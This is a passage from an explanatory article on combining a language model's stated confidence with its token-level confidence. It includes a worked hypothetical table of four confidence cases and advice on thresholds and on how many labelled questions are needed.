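The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the prompt for simple voting didn't ask for confidence, and asking for it might have changed the answers. A simple vote among the same replies that supplied the scores would have controlled for this. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration on one small model, and it doesn't show that the same gain would appear elsewhere.

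### Using high and low scores together

A developer with access to both stated confidence and token confidence can sort answers into four cases, by whether each score is high or low. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating high stated confidence with low token confidence as a warning, and responding by flagging the answer, abstaining, reranking the candidates or sampling more answers. They didn't test this advice.

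In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 600 are right. Token confidence is high for 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Stated confidence is high for 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The two scores are unrelated within each group.

| Stated confidence | Token confidence | Answers | Share correct | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 432 | 78% | Accept if this accuracy is good enough, with spot checks |
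| High | Low | 288 | 50% | Withhold the stated number; sample more answers or check |
| Low | High | 148 | 57% | Check whether the question is ambiguous or has no knowable answer |
| Low | Low | 132 | 27% | Abstain or send to a person |

Answers with high stated confidence and low token confidence are more likely to be right than answers where both scores are low, so disagreement between the scores is not extra evidence of an error here. The disagreement matters because a user would see a high number beside an answer that is right only half the time. Even when both scores are high, 22% of the answers are wrong.

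How a developer should respond also depends on the type of question and model. For free-text answers, the developer should group sampled answers by meaning before treating low token confidence as a sign of uncertainty. For a reasoning model, high token confidence is less informative, so the developer should give more weight to low stated confidence.

Before using a table like this, a developer needs labelled questions from the same task, answered by the same model with the same prompt. The developer should set the thresholds on one part of the data and measure accuracy in each case on another. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 is a poor choice when the model's stated confidence is almost always high, because the cases with low stated confidence will contain too few questions to support separate rules.

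The rare cases determine how many labelled questions the developer needs. If a case contains 50 answers and 70% of them are correct, the 95% margin of error for that accuracy is about 13 percentage points. If the case contains 5% of all answers, the developer needs about 1,000 labelled questions to get those 50 answers.

The combined rule also needs to beat the better single score when both reject the same number of answers, because accepting only answers with two high scores usually raises accuracy, but so does a stricter threshold on token confidence alone. If the developer changes the model or the wording of the prompt, the thresholds need testing again.
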